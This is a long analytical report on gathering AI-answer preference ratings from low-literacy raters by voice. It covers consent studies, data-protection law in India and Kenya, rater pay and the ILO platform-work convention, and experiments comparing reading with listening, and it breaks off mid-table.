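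About one volunteer in ten asked for changes to the Fula narration, which used a dialect that was not generally acceptable locally. People from the area therefore need to hear a translation, even if it has been checked for correctness.

This pilot had no comparison group, but the main study did. In *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 311 adults eligible for the malaria trial either to watch the film or to hear a trained field worker explain the trial in their language, which was the usual practice. About three quarters had no formal education. Everyone then took a 26-question spoken test the same day and again at visits over the next four weeks.

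| | Film | Spoken explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 155 | 156 |
| Length | 19 minutes | 30–35 minutes |
| Median score on the first day | 64% | 40% |
| Projected median time until the score fell by half | 67 days | 41 days |

The film group also scored higher at every later visit. This is good evidence that the film worked better than the usual explanation, though with a score of 64%, the film group still did not understand a lot. The spoken group's 40% may overstate how much they understood. In the pilot, answering "I don't know" earned between a fifth and a third of the marks, depending on the type of question. If the main study used the same scoring, someone who gave that answer to every question would have scored between 20% and 33%.

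The published results contain two inconsistencies. The film group's median was 67% for women and 68% for men, so the reported overall median of 64% cannot be right, though this hardly matters next to a gap of more than 20 points. The second inconsistency matters more for low-literacy raters. According to the text, people with formal education understood more, but the accompanying table shows them scoring slightly lower in both groups. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found no clear effect of education in either direction, so the study can't establish whether schooling helps people understand a spoken explanation.

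In focus groups with 119 of the participants, most people who had heard the spoken explanation felt it was morally wrong to leave a study early, while most of those who had seen the film said they were free to go. One said people had always thought doctors would be angry if they left, but the film had taught them otherwise. Participants generally saw a signature or thumbprint as a commitment. One participant said that a person who puts a hand to the paper has "promised to be part of the study". A thumbprint may therefore make it harder to quit, even when the form allows it. A rating project could have everyone practise stopping a session early and then pay them on the spot, so they see that nothing bad happens.

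The experiment doesn't show which part of the film helped. The film had pictures and gave everyone the same words, whereas the spoken explanation depended on the field worker's skill. A good recording played over the phone would also give everyone the same words, but without the pictures. Some people disliked the film. One found the repetition boring, and another preferred talking face to face because it was easier to ask questions.

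A review of consent studies, cited in the pilot paper, also found that conversation helps. Extra discussion with a staff member raised comprehension by about half a standard deviation, a moderate gain. Multimedia raised it by less, and that result could have been due to chance. The studies took place in richer countries with high literacy, so they may have little bearing on the Gambia. A reasonable approach is to play a recording, then have a staff member answer the rater's questions and ask the rater to explain back what they heard.

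Later studies are broadly encouraging, but there are few of them. *Electronic informed consent*, a 2023 systematic review, found only five studies that measured comprehension as a main outcome, including the Gambian one. In another of the five, a video followed by a paper form improved understanding of some points, such as whom to contact with questions. *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video*, a 2025 trial with young people, found that those who watched a video understood the study no worse than those given written information. Participants suggested that video would be particularly useful for older people who cannot read.

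### A survey that did not mention the AI

For the voice survey in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar in November and December 2025, Maurya obtained spoken consent from each woman in the language she preferred. The women heard that their answers would be anonymous and used only for research, and that they could skip any question or stop at any time. But nobody told them that the voice asking the questions was an AI system. The local health workers who advised on the design and helped choose the voice did not know either.

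The survey also had no formal approval from an ethics board. Maurya describes it as minimal-risk and says it followed standard guidelines. That risk rating is debatable, because the survey asked married women whether they used contraception and who decided whether they would have another child, and a husband who overheard the answers might have reacted badly. An outside board could have asked where the women would take the calls and what they should do if someone walked in. Watts and colleagues report that Pariksha, which asked for much less personal information, had approval from an institutional review board and from Karya.

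Maurya's reason for not mentioning the AI is that the women had little experience of such systems, so a proper explanation might have required extra training to avoid confusion. This concern has some merit, because "You are talking to a computer" could lead someone to believe that no human would ever see her answers, or that the machine knew who she was.

It is still a weak reason for saying nothing. The Gambian team explained an inherited enzyme deficiency to people with no schooling, and a sentence such as "this is a machine, not a woman, and people will study your answers later" is much easier to understand. The most elaborate version of the survey also made the mistake more likely, because it used a woman's voice and imitated ordinary conversation. A woman might have told another woman things she would not have told a machine, or the reverse, so she should have known which she was talking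 to when she decided what to say.

Maurya acknowledges that this limited the women's consent and autonomy, and plans a study comparing disclosure with non-disclosure. That study would be useful, but a rating project should disclose the AI without waiting for it, because the rest of the consent script would be meaningless if raters didn't know they were judging an AI.

The survey collected no names or similar details, but the calls ran through a commercial phone platform, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini checked whether each answer fitted the question. A project that uses similar tools should tell people that outside companies will process what they say.

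### Data protection law in India and Kenya

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital data about anyone who can be identified from it. An organisation that relies on consent must give people a notice explaining what data it wants and why, how to withdraw consent, and how to complain. Consent must be free, specific and informed, and people must give it through a clear action, not silence. They must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The 2025 rules add that the notice must use plain language and make sense without any other document. The act has no special category for voice recordings, so they get the same protection as other personal data.

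People can choose to receive the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. This helps someone who reads Tamil much more than someone who can't read or who speaks an unlisted language such as Bhili. Even a flawless Hindi notice may not be enough to get informed consent from such a person, so a team should treat the written notice as a minimum and also explain it aloud.

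Most of these duties are not yet enforceable. The core obligations begin on 14 May 2027 according to the Delhi government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*, or on 13 May according to Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026). Companies can now apply to the Data Protection Board to become consent managers, through which people will be able to give, review and withdraw consent. But the Board had no chairperson or members as of 14 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). A rater with a complaint would therefore be wise to also get a phone number for someone at the project.

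India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that the Indian government has issued an order clarifying consent for children and people with disabilities. Teams should not extend such provisions to adults who cannot read. These adults can decide for themselves once someone has explained the choice, and asking a husband to consent on his wife's behalf would take that decision away from her.

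Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is already in force and is stricter about voice. It treats biometric data, which it defines to include voice recognition, as sensitive. An ordinary recording probably falls under this definition only when someone processes it to identify the speaker, as a project would if it used voices to check who is on the line. Consent must be express and informed, and sending sensitive data out of the country requires both consent and safeguards. A team storing Kenyan recordings on servers abroad should therefore say so in its spoken script.

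### What ten rupees per item comes to

Watts and colleagues report that Pariksha paid Rs 10 per item and that an item took about five minutes. A worker who didn't take breaks would earn Rs 120 an hour, or about $1.45 at 2024 exchange rates, and Rs 960 over an eight-hour day.

The paper says that Karya pays several times India's minimum wage. Whether Pariksha did depends on the minimum used, because rates vary by state, occupation and skill. Pariksha paid more than five times India's national floor, which was Rs 178 a day in 2024 and only advisory. But it paid only about 1.2 times the central government's minimum for unskilled construction workers in the largest cities, which was Rs 783 a day from October 2024. The claim is therefore fair for a village in a low-wage state but misleading for Delhi. Both comparisons are based on eight hours of uninterrupted work, which few people doing phone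 tasks at home will manage.

The published figures for Karya's pay are much higher. *Turning Rural India into Data Mining Hubs*, a magazine article in AIM, reports that Karya pays workers at least $5 an hour and as much as $30, depending on skill. Five dollars was about Rs 415 in 2024, nearly three and a half times Pariksha's rate. To earn that much at Rs 10 per item, a worker would have to finish an item every 87 seconds.

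Part of the gap may come from how the team counted items. Workers who scored a single answer gave it three marks, and the team counted each mark as a separate item. If the five minutes covered all three marks and workers received Rs 10 per mark, they earned Rs 360 an hour, which is close to the reported minimum. But this explanation does not apply to comparisons between two answers, which made up more than 70% of the items.

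The five minutes may include breaks, or Karya may have added bonuses that the paper does not mention. Breaks probably don't explain everything, since workers had to read two answers of up to 300 words and record a reason. The minimum may also not have applied to every project. Time logs and payment records would settle the question, and future projects should publish median hourly earnings as well as the price per item.

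Workers in Samiksha's pilot received Rs 20 for each answer they evaluated, according to Hamna and colleagues. To earn $5 an hour at that rate, a worker would need to finish each evaluation in under three minutes, which sounds difficult for a task with several voice notes.

Paying raters more would not have cost Microsoft much. Pariksha's roughly 91,000 judgments cost about $11,000 at Rs 10 each. Paying $5 an hour for the 7,600 hours they took would have cost about $38,000. A small non-profit might not be able to afford the difference, though. At the higher rate, $11,000 would buy only about 26,000 judgments.

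### Why a flat rate underpays listeners

A piece rate that is fair to readers can underpay listeners. Suppose a reader spends five minutes on an item, half of it reading two 300-word answers and half thinking and recording a reason. A listener needs four minutes to hear the same answers at an ordinary speaking pace, so the item takes six and a half minutes, or eight and a half if the listener replays one answer.

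| Rater | Minutes per item | Hourly pay at Rs 10 per item | Price per item for Rs 120 an hour | Price per item for Rs 415 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 5 | Rs 120 | Rs 10 | Rs 35 |
| Listener | 6.5 | Rs 92 | Rs 13 | Rs 45 |
| Listener who replays one answer | 8.5 | Rs 71 | Rs 17 | Rs 59 |

These times are illustrative, but the problem does not depend on the exact numbers. The most careful listener earns the least, so the pay scheme discourages people from replaying an answer they did not catch. It would also make it harder to compare readers with listeners, because worse labels from listeners might come from rushing rather than from hearing the answers.

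Hourly pay removes the pressure to rush, but it also pays raters for time when they aren't working. A compromise is to pay for the exact length of the audio, a fixed allowance for thinking and answering, and one replay, whether or not the rater uses it. The team can calculate this before anyone starts, and staff can explain it in a sentence: "The pay for each pair is set before you start, and it includes time to listen again."

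AIM reports that Karya's workers are paid by bank transfer or phone payment within 10 to 15 days, after someone has validated their tasks. Validation makes sense for recordings, which may be inaudible, but for preference labels it can suggest that there is a right answer and that disagreement may cost the worker her pay. Teams should pay for every honest attempt and deal with careless raters separately. They should also check whose account receives the money, since a payment to a husband's phone may never reach the woman who did the work.

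### Intermediaries, royalties and shared licences

Low pay in data work often comes from the number of companies between the client and the worker. According to AIM, a chain of vendors can leave the last person with $1 or $2 an hour, a range that includes Pariksha's apparent $1.45. Pay can be this low even with one intermediary. Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama reportedly took home less than $2 an hour, although OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. The difference had to cover managers, offices and other costs as well as any profit, so it does not by itself prove exploitation. Still, a client that cares about wages should ask what the worker receives and not only what the contract costs.

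Total earnings are also modest for most people, and a good hourly rate does not help much if there are only a few hours of work. By early 2026, Karya had paid $3.2 million in wages to about 134,600 workers, an average of roughly $24 each since it started. Some workers have earned $1,500 or $3,000, so many others must have earned very little.

Karya has also promised workers royalties, a share of the money when it sells a dataset again. This makes most sense for speech recordings, which many companies can use for years. Preference labels lose value faster because they compare answers from models that soon become obsolete. If someone had bought Pariksha's labels for $10,000 and half had gone to the workers, they would have earned about Rs 4.6 more per judgment. That would be a useful bonus on top of Rs 10, but not a replacement for a decent wage. If a project releases its data for free, there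 may be no revenue to share. Royalties also require the project to keep people's contact and payment details for years, which conflicts with a promise to delete them.

A community data licence is meant to benefit the group instead of tracking each contributor. Local researchers might use the data free, while large foreign companies pay a fee that goes towards more data collection or a village fund. This avoids thousands of tiny payments, but somebody has to decide who represents the community. If the committee representing it consists of educated men from the district town, a woman who supplied the labels may have no more say than she would have had with a company. When asking for consent, staff should explain the licence aloud, including who controls the money, and should not present a possible future benefit as part of the wage.

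### The new platform-work convention

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted its first convention on platform work. It covers online work and self-employed people, according to ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*. The convention would probably apply to a company that distributes rating tasks through an app, but it might not apply to a university team that phones 60 women itself, because the definition of a platform requires automated decision-making.

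The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would require platforms to pay workers on time and in full, and to give them easily understandable information about their pay. Workers could ask to see, correct or erase their personal data. But the minimum wage guarantee applies only to people in an employment relationship. Governments must consider extending it to other workers, but may decide not to. A self-employed rater paid per task could therefore get clearer information about their pay without being paid more.

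Under the convention, a worker can request a written explanation when an automated system makes a significant decision that harms them, such as cutting off access to tasks. A rater who reads little would need someone to explain the decision aloud, and the convention does not specifically provide for that.

The convention is not yet binding. It takes effect 12 months after two countries ratify it, which will be June 2027 at the earliest, and it will bind only countries that ratify it. It passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India's labour laws* reports that India's employer and worker delegates voted for it while the government abstained. Quick ratification by India therefore seems unlikely. Projects can still adopt the convention's standards voluntarily and extend the minimum wage to everyone.

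### Can pay be too high?

One objection to paying poor people well is that it may be an undue inducement, meaning an offer so attractive that it leads people to ignore a serious risk or lie about whether they qualify. Persuading people to take part isn't enough to make an offer undue, because all wages persuade people to do things they would not do for free.

The first worry, that high pay will lead people to overlook risks, is weak for ordinary rating work, because comparing two answers about crop insurance is not dangerous. It is more serious when the answers describe violence or abuse, but even then lowering pay is a poor remedy. Someone with no other income may accept a distressing job at $1.45 an hour as readily as at $5, and would earn less for doing it.

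The Gambian focus groups suggest that explaining the risks better is a better remedy than reducing the benefits, which would not teach anyone about side effects. Participants said they needed incentives to join and stay, and most had free medical care in mind. The benefits attracted both those who had heard only the spoken explanation and those who had seen the film, but the film explained the dangers better. Most people who had heard only the spoken explanation could not describe the risks, while those who had seen the film could often name the side effects.

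The worry about lying is more serious, though hiring readers and non-readers on the same terms removes one motive for it. Good pay can also attract people the project did not intend to recruit. According to AIM, the first 100 downloads of Karya's app came from urban men who could do higher-level jobs, and Karya turned to local non-profits to find workers. A husband may take over the phone from his wife once he learns what the task pays. Better recruitment and occasional checks on who is answering can address these problems without cutting everyone's wages.

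The opposing argument is that low pay exploits people's lack of alternatives. Even if a rater freely accepts Rs 10 and is better off for it, the company may still be taking an unfair share of what her work is worth. Defenders of low rates can reply that some income is better than none and that higher wages mean fewer jobs. This reply has some merit for a non-profit with a fixed budget, but much less for a large AI company, for which rating costs of this size are trivial.

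The case against exploiting raters is considerably stronger than the case against paying them generously. DeepMind's policy guaranteed at least a local living wage to the British graduates who rated Sparrow, and it is hard to see why a woman in rural Bihar should get less protection because she is poorer. A sensible minimum is the living wage for the area, calculated from the time a careful listener needs for each item. Raters who stop early should receive full pay for the items they have finished, and staff should tell everyone before the first pair that their pay does not depend on which answers they give.

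## Does hearing an answer change the judgment?

Listening could make raters less accurate, or it could leave them just as accurate but change which answers they like. Hiring more raters can make up for some lost accuracy, but it won't remove a difference in taste, and a team building a phone service shouldn't want to remove it.

Three experiments directly compare reading with listening. *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether listeners can tell if a passage answers a question. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) compared scores for the same chatbot answers in text and audio, then collected a large set of preference labels from listeners. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared preferences in the most detail. All three used English text and synthetic voices.

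### Accuracy and time

To measure accuracy, Roy and colleagues used passages whose relevance professional assessors had already judged for a search-engine competition. They recruited 49 native English speakers through a crowd-working platform and randomly assigned 25 to read and 24 to listen. For each of 40 questions, participants judged one passage as relevant, somewhat relevant or not relevant, or said they did not know. Listeners could pause or restart a clip but not skip ahead or speed it up, and the answer form appeared once half the clip had played.

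Readers were right 68.4% of the time and listeners 65.9%. An equivalence test showed that the true gap was probably smaller than 7.5 percentage points, a margin the researchers chose because search systems can tolerate about that many errors in their training data. Majority votes of about eight people per passage raised accuracy to 79% for readers and 76% for listeners. Both groups were right only about half the time on the "somewhat relevant" passages.

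| Words in passage | Readers correct | Listeners correct | Readers' majority vote | Listeners' majority vote | Seconds, reading | Seconds, listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–32 | 66.7% | 67.7% | 75% | 79% | 14 | 17 |
| 33–53 | 74.5% | 64.1% | 83% | 79% | 15 | 25 |
| 54–74 | 66.5% | 72.4% | 79% | 79% | 15 | 28 |
| 90–120 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 75% | 67% | 21 | 31 |
| 121–151 | 74.0% | 64.0% | 92% | 79% | 22 | 45 |

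The clearest effect of listening is that it takes longer. For answers over 120 words, it took about twice as long as reading, even though many listeners responded before the clip had finished.

The effect of length on accuracy is much less certain. On the longest passages, the majority vote was right 92% of the time for readers and 79% for listeners, but there were only 24 such passages, so the difference is three passages (22 right against 19). Listeners were ten points behind readers on passages of 33 to 53 words and six points ahead on those of 54 to 74, which looks more like noise than a steady decline. Listeners also agreed with each other less than readers did on the longest passages, so long clips may be a real problem, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

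It also didn't test anything as long as a typical chatbot answer. The longest clip lasted 70 seconds, while a pair of 300-word answers takes about four minutes to hear.

Comparing things by ear may be harder than judging them one at a time. In an experiment by Vtyurina and colleagues, described by Roy and colleagues, people read or heard five Google results. Listeners were as good as readers at finding the best result but worse at ranking them all. In a much older experiment by Tombros and Crestani, people were slower and less accurate when someone read them a list of documents, in person or by telephone, than when they saw it on a screen.

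Listeners in the 2023 experiment reported much less frustration than readers (1.8 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and rated their own performance higher (5.7 against 4.2), although they were no more accurate. A project therefore shouldn't rely on raters to say when a listening task has become too hard.

### Who struggles to listen

Before the main task, everyone took a Stroop test, in which a colour word appears in letters of a different colour, such as "blue" in red letters, and the person has to name the colour of the letters. People who are good at ignoring distractions slow down less when the word and colour conflict. Roy and colleagues split the participants into two groups at the median score.

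Listeners who were better at ignoring distractions were right 70.5% of the time, and the other listeners 59.5%. Readers who were bad at ignoring distractions still scored 70.0%, so being easily distracted seemed to matter only for listeners. A separate test of working memory, in which people remembered letters while doing sums, did not predict accuracy in either group.

This result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the researchers tested 35 effects, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. This one had a p-value of 0.03. On the other hand, people took part wherever they were, and the researchers did not control background noise. A woman rating answers in a crowded house on a borrowed phone would probably face more distraction than these participants did.

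A team repeating this analysis with low-literacy raters will need a different test. The Stroop test works because people who read well cannot help reading the word, so someone who cannot read would find it easy because the word would not distract them.

### What listeners want from an answer

Cho and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 80 requests that someone might make to a voice assistant, such as how to start running. Three raters judged each answer as text and as audio, on scales from 0 to 2. The same people did both tasks, in random order.

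| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The last three differences are statistically significant, and the difference for length is by far the largest. Raters who marked an answer down for its length or amount of information nearly always thought it had too much, so an answer that is comfortable to read can still be too long when heard aloud.

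Almost every answer received full marks for correctness from both listeners and readers, so there were hardly any errors to miss. The results therefore don't show whether listeners are as good as readers at spotting errors. A proper test would plant mistakes in some of the answers and count how many each group caught.

The published agreement figures also call for some caution. Heard answers had an average relevance score of 2.00, so at most one of the 240 ratings can have been below the maximum. Krippendorff's alpha would then be 0 or undefined, but the reported value is 0.983, which is probably the percentage of ratings that matched.

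### A training set made by ear

The same team then built SpeechPref, a set of more than 20,000 pairs of answers labelled by people who only heard them. To get varied answers, the researchers combined three models, three settings for randomness and four sets of instructions, some of which asked for answers that were short, simple and easy to say aloud. They also included the human-written answers from the original collection of requests. Raters had to listen to the whole request and both full answers before choosing. They marked one answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and wrote a short reason. "Negligibly better" counted as a tie.

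The 71 raters came from countries where English is the main language. Each began with ten pairs that the researchers had also labelled, and could continue only if their reasons made sense and their choices agreed closely enough with the researchers' (a kappa above 0.6). Anyone who fell short got feedback and ten more pairs, as many times as necessary. The team then checked a small sample of every hundred labels.

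This training probably removed careless raters, but it may also have taught people the researchers' taste. The researchers had studied advice for radio journalists, which recommends short and simple sentences. Someone who preferred long answers might have had to change their mind to get the work. The problem would be worse with low-literacy raters. If a team of graduates trains them until they agree with graduates, their labels will look reliable but add very little.

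Cho and colleagues used SpeechPref to train OLMo and Falcon, two small models that are now very old. They mainly used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model directly, without a reward model, so that chosen answers become more likely than rejected ones. Training through a reward model gave similar results. They also tried simply giving the models detailed instructions and examples of good spoken answers.

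| Version | Average words, OLMo | Average words, Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 211 | 45 |
| Trained on SpeechPref | 175 | 41 |
| Instructions and examples | 109 | 48 |
| Both | 96 | 51 |

OLMo had been wordy and became much briefer, mostly because of the instructions. Falcon was already brief, and its best version was slightly longer than the original but much easier to follow. Its score on a standard readability measure rose from 50 to 70. So models learned more from the labels than to keep answers short.

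People who heard 60 pairs of answers from each comparison preferred models given both training and instructions to models given only instructions, by 19 percentage points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Ten points is only six pairs, so the Falcon result could easily be luck. After training, Falcon also began to give some answers that were too terse and others that offered to say more without answering the question.

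The experiment lacks a model trained on readers' labels for the same pairs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from listening and how much any 20,000 careful labels would have produced.

### How readers and listeners score the same answers

Broukhim and colleagues had one group of people read the answers and another group listen to them. They took 100 prompts, each with two answers, from PRISM, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and removed anything offensive or distressing. They recruited 106 people in the United States and excluded 12 who preferred a nonsensical answer in an attention check. The remaining 94 each received 20 prompts, so about nine readers and nine listeners judged each answer.

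Everyone read the conversation so far, then received the two answers one after the other. They scored each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, then chose a winner or a tie. Listeners had to hear each clip in full once and could then replay it.

Listeners agreed with each other at least as well as readers did. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers, was 0.31 for a single listener and 0.24 for a single reader. When the ratings of about nine people were averaged, it was 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers. These differences could be due to chance.

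Listening trials took 136 seconds on average and reading trials 79, so listeners needed 47 minutes for work that took readers 27. The two groups found the task equally difficult, and their scores did not drift as the session went on. This suggests that sessions of up to an hour are workable, at least with people who are used to such tasks.

Listeners chose a winner on the basis of smaller score differences than readers did. When readers picked one answer over the other, their scores for the two differed by 42 points on average (median 34), compared with 28 points (median 20) for listeners. If a team collects scores, later converts them into preference labels, and treats any gap under 30 points as a tie, which might seem sensible for readers, it would discard more than half of the choices listeners made.

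Listeners also scored answers about six points higher overall. If a team gave some answers to readers and others to listeners and then pooled the scores, the heard answers would look better than they are.

Longer answers received higher scores in both groups, but the effect was weaker for listeners. An increase of one standard deviation in length (a typical difference between answers) went with a rise of 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners. The difference between the groups is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it fits Cho and colleagues' finding that people tire of long answers more quickly when they hear them. The higher scores may not be entirely due to length bias, because some longer answers are better.

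People also scored the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. This recency effect did not detectably differ between readers and listeners. In this experiment readers saw the answers one after the other too, so the effect seems to come from presenting answers in sequence, which is unavoidable on a phone call, rather than from the sound.

An effect of 2.6 points is small next to the typical 28-point gap between a listener's winner and loser, but it can decide close comparisons. If each answer comes second for half of the raters, the effect mostly cancels out in the average, although individual raters will disagree more. Replaying the first answer might also help. Listeners did this unprompted in 23% of trials, but the experiment didn't test whether it reduced the effect.

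### Do readers and listeners choose different winners?

In the paper, readers and listeners preferred the same answer, based on average scores, on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Chance alone would produce about 50 matches. Broukhim and colleagues take this as a sign that developers cannot assume preferences collected from text apply to speech.

But two groups of readers would also disagree on some prompts, and the 53% is hard to interpret without knowing how many. As a partial check, reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers took 30 of the prompts, split each panel into random halves 400 times, and measured how often the two halves picked the same winner. The halves agreed on 54.3% of prompts in the reading panel and 56.4% in the listening panel, with uncertainty ranges running from 43% to about 70%. Readers therefore agreed with listeners about as often as with other readers, and the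 53% on its own is not evidence that listening changes the judgment.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because half a panel is noisier than a whole one. A rough correction is possible. If the preferences of two panels have a correlation of r and follow a bell curve, they pick the same winner with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Agreement of 54.3% between half-panels of readers and 56.4% between half-panels of listeners implies correlations of only about 0.13 and 0.20. Doubling the size of each half raises these to about 0.24 and 0.33, so two full panels of readers should agree on about 58% of these prompts and two full panels of listeners on about 61%. If the format made no difference, a full panel of readers and one of listeners would agree on about 59%. With 100 prompts, sampling error is about ten points either way, so the observed 53% is also compatible with the format making no difference.

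However, the 30 prompts may not be typical, since individual raters agreed less on them than on all 100. The true baseline for all 100 is therefore probably higher than 59%, perhaps high enough to leave a real gap. The data are public, so anyone could quickly settle this by repeating the split on every prompt.

Panels with a reliability of 0.74 or 0.81 can still barely agree with themselves on a winner, probably because the reliability figures cover 200 answers to 100 different prompts. Raters can agree that the answers to one prompt are good and the answers to another are poor, and still disagree about which of two similar answers to the same prompt is better. Preference labels depend entirely on agreement about which answer is better, so a project should measure that agreement directly.

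The paper has better evidence elsewhere that listening matters. For each rater and prompt, Broukhim and colleagues subtracted the score for one answer from the score for the other. They first fitted a model in which listening shifted this difference by the same amount on every prompt, and the shift was indistinguishable from zero. When they let the shift vary between prompts, the fit improved by much more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The shifts had a standard deviation of about 13 points. If they follow a bell curve, listening moved the preference by more than 13 points in either direction on roughly a third of prompts, which is enough to change which answer wins when the scores are close.

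Two examples show how this might happen. One user asked for an interesting fact about fish. Readers preferred an answer with three facts, while listeners preferred the one that gave a single fact, as requested. Another user asked for something light to watch, and one of the answers ended with invented dialogue. Readers gave that answer 68 and the alternative 66. Listeners, who could not skip the dialogue, gave them 34 and 75.

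In a third case, the user wanted a six-month storyline for professional wrestling. One answer told a livelier story but crowned the champion after three months and then broke off. Readers marked it down, while listeners noticed the abrupt ending but liked the story anyway. It is harder to check by ear whether an answer is complete, which would be more worrying if the answer were a medical treatment plan. These were the three largest disagreements out of 100, so chance probably makes them look larger than they really are.

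Readers and listeners also chose different winners on 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others. Listeners had to read the conversation and then hear the answers, and this switch may have made the connection harder to follow. But the answers to these prompts may also have been closer in quality, in which case two groups of readers would have disagreed more often too.

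### Does the voice matter?

Listeners judge the voice as well as the words. In the main experiment, people who thought a clip sounded better also scored its content higher, though adjusting for this did not remove the effects of order or length. To see whether the results depended on the one synthetic voice used, Broukhim and colleagues repeated the experiment on 30 prompts with three other voices, each rated by 15 to 17 people.

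| Format | Words per minute | Average score gap when choosing a winner | Extra points for a longer answer | Reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | 41 | 5.3 | 0.15 |
| Original voice | 158 | 29 | 4.7 | 0.29 |
| Male voice | 144 | 28 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| Expressive voice | 200 | 37 | 6.7 | 0.27 |
| Higher-pitched female voice | 131 | 26 | 3.0 | 0.15 |

The smaller score gap appeared with the original, male and higher-pitched voices. The gap with the expressive voice fell between the gap with those voices and the gap with text, and was closer to text, so part of the effect may come from flat voices making all answers sound alike. The recency effect did not differ detectably between voices.

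The finding that listeners have a weaker length bias is less dependable. With the expressive voice, listeners rewarded length at least as much as readers did. That voice was the fastest, and listeners rewarded length least with the two slowest. Perhaps listeners put up with a long answer if it doesn't take long to hear. Four voices are too few to establish this, but a team can't count on audio to prevent length bias.

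Reliability was lowest with the higher-pitched voice, and listeners rated its sound quality 18.5 points below the original's. This could be a serious problem in languages with poor text-to-speech software, where any disagreement between raters may come from the voice.

In another follow-up, people heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it. This is the closest any of the three experiments came to testing speech-only rating, and the results are mixed. On the same 30 prompts, the reliability of a panel's average was 0.66 when people read the conversation and then heard the answers. It was 0.45 when they heard both with a different voice for each speaker, and 0.25 when one voice read everything. It was also 0.45 for people who read both.

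Of the 22 raters who heard only one voice, 10 gave nearly the same score to every answer, compared with 2 of the 23 who heard two voices. The raters who heard one voice may have lost track of who was speaking and stopped trying, or, as the researchers acknowledge, that group may by chance have included more people who would have scored this way anyway. Using two voices still looks like an easy precaution.

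### Would people who read little judge in the same way?

Everyone in the 2023 and 2026 experiments had at least finished high school, and most had a degree. Cho and colleagues do not report their raters' schooling, but those raters had to read questions on a screen and write down their reasons. All three studies therefore tested listening among literate people, and research on literacy and thinking offers only indirect guidance about anyone else.

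Adults who never went to school tend to do worse on formal tests of verbal memory, such as repeating a string of digits or a made-up word. The gap is often smaller for familiar words and for stories. One likely reason is that learning an alphabet gives people practice in breaking words into sounds, which helps them remember made-up words. A plainly worded answer about when to sow millet is more like a story than a string of digits, so low-literacy raters may remember it well. An answer full of drug names and the initials of government schemes might be much harder for them to remember and compare.

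People who cannot read get nearly all their information by ear, and some may be better at listening than a graduate who is used to checking things on a screen. But chatbot answers are usually written in long sentences and formal words that people mostly learn by reading. Even Cho and colleagues' raters found such answers a little harder to understand when spoken. If low-literacy raters do badly on them, the cause may be the style rather than the raters' judgment.

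Schooling also teaches people how to take tests. Pupils get used to choosing from given options and reasoning about hypothetical people, and adults with little schooling are often less willing to draw conclusions about situations outside their experience. A rater who hears a question from an unknown farmer might say that she can't choose the better advice without knowing his land. Her reply is reasonable, but it would look as if she had misunderstood the task.

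Any of these differences is hard to attribute to literacy itself, because people who cannot read have usually had less schooling and are often older and poorer. Poor hearing, illness, tiredness and worry about money can all lower scores on tests of memory or attention. Some communities teach a script outside school, so researchers can study reading and schooling separately. Schooling seems to explain more of the difference in test performance than reading does.

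A rating project could partly separate the effects of reading and schooling by comparing people who spent the same number of years at school. The comparison would still be imperfect, because those who learned to read may have had better teachers or more help at home. Offering places in an adult reading class by lottery, then testing everyone a year later, would give much stronger evidence about reading, but few rating projects could wait that long.

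The remedy for a gap between readers and non-readers depends on its cause. If the gap arises because the task is unfamiliar, it should shrink with practice. Practice will not help raters who cannot hear the clip, and those who forget the first answer may need shorter answers.

The extra time that listening takes is the result from literate listeners most likely to apply to low-literacy raters, since a clip lasts equally long for everyone. The recency effect probably applies too, and could be larger for people who find the first answer hard to remember. The smaller score gap is much less certain to apply, because it depends on how people use a 100-point slider, which many low-literacy raters will never have seen. Longer answers could raise or lower ratings. Listeners in these experiments were impatient with long answers, but the patients and carers served by Samiksha's partner organisations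 reportedly preferred them.

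## Designing a task that needs no reading

In the listening experiments, people still had to read something, such as a question on a screen or the labels on a form. A task for low-literacy raters has to replace this text with sounds, pictures and number keys. Most of the fieldwork on how to do this concerns banking, farming advice and surveys, and much of it predates cheap smartphones. It is still useful because some of the participants read little or nothing.

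### A phone call or an app

A phone call works on the cheapest handset and needs no internet connection. An app needs a better phone, but it can show pictures and let people replay an answer with one tap.

In *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (2011), Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues compared three mobile interfaces with 58 adults from slums in Bangalore who could read isolated words at most. Each person tried to send 400 rupees to a relative using a text menu, a spoken menu over the phone, or a screen of drawings with recorded instructions.

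| | Text menu | Spoken menu | Drawings with recorded voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 18 | 20 |
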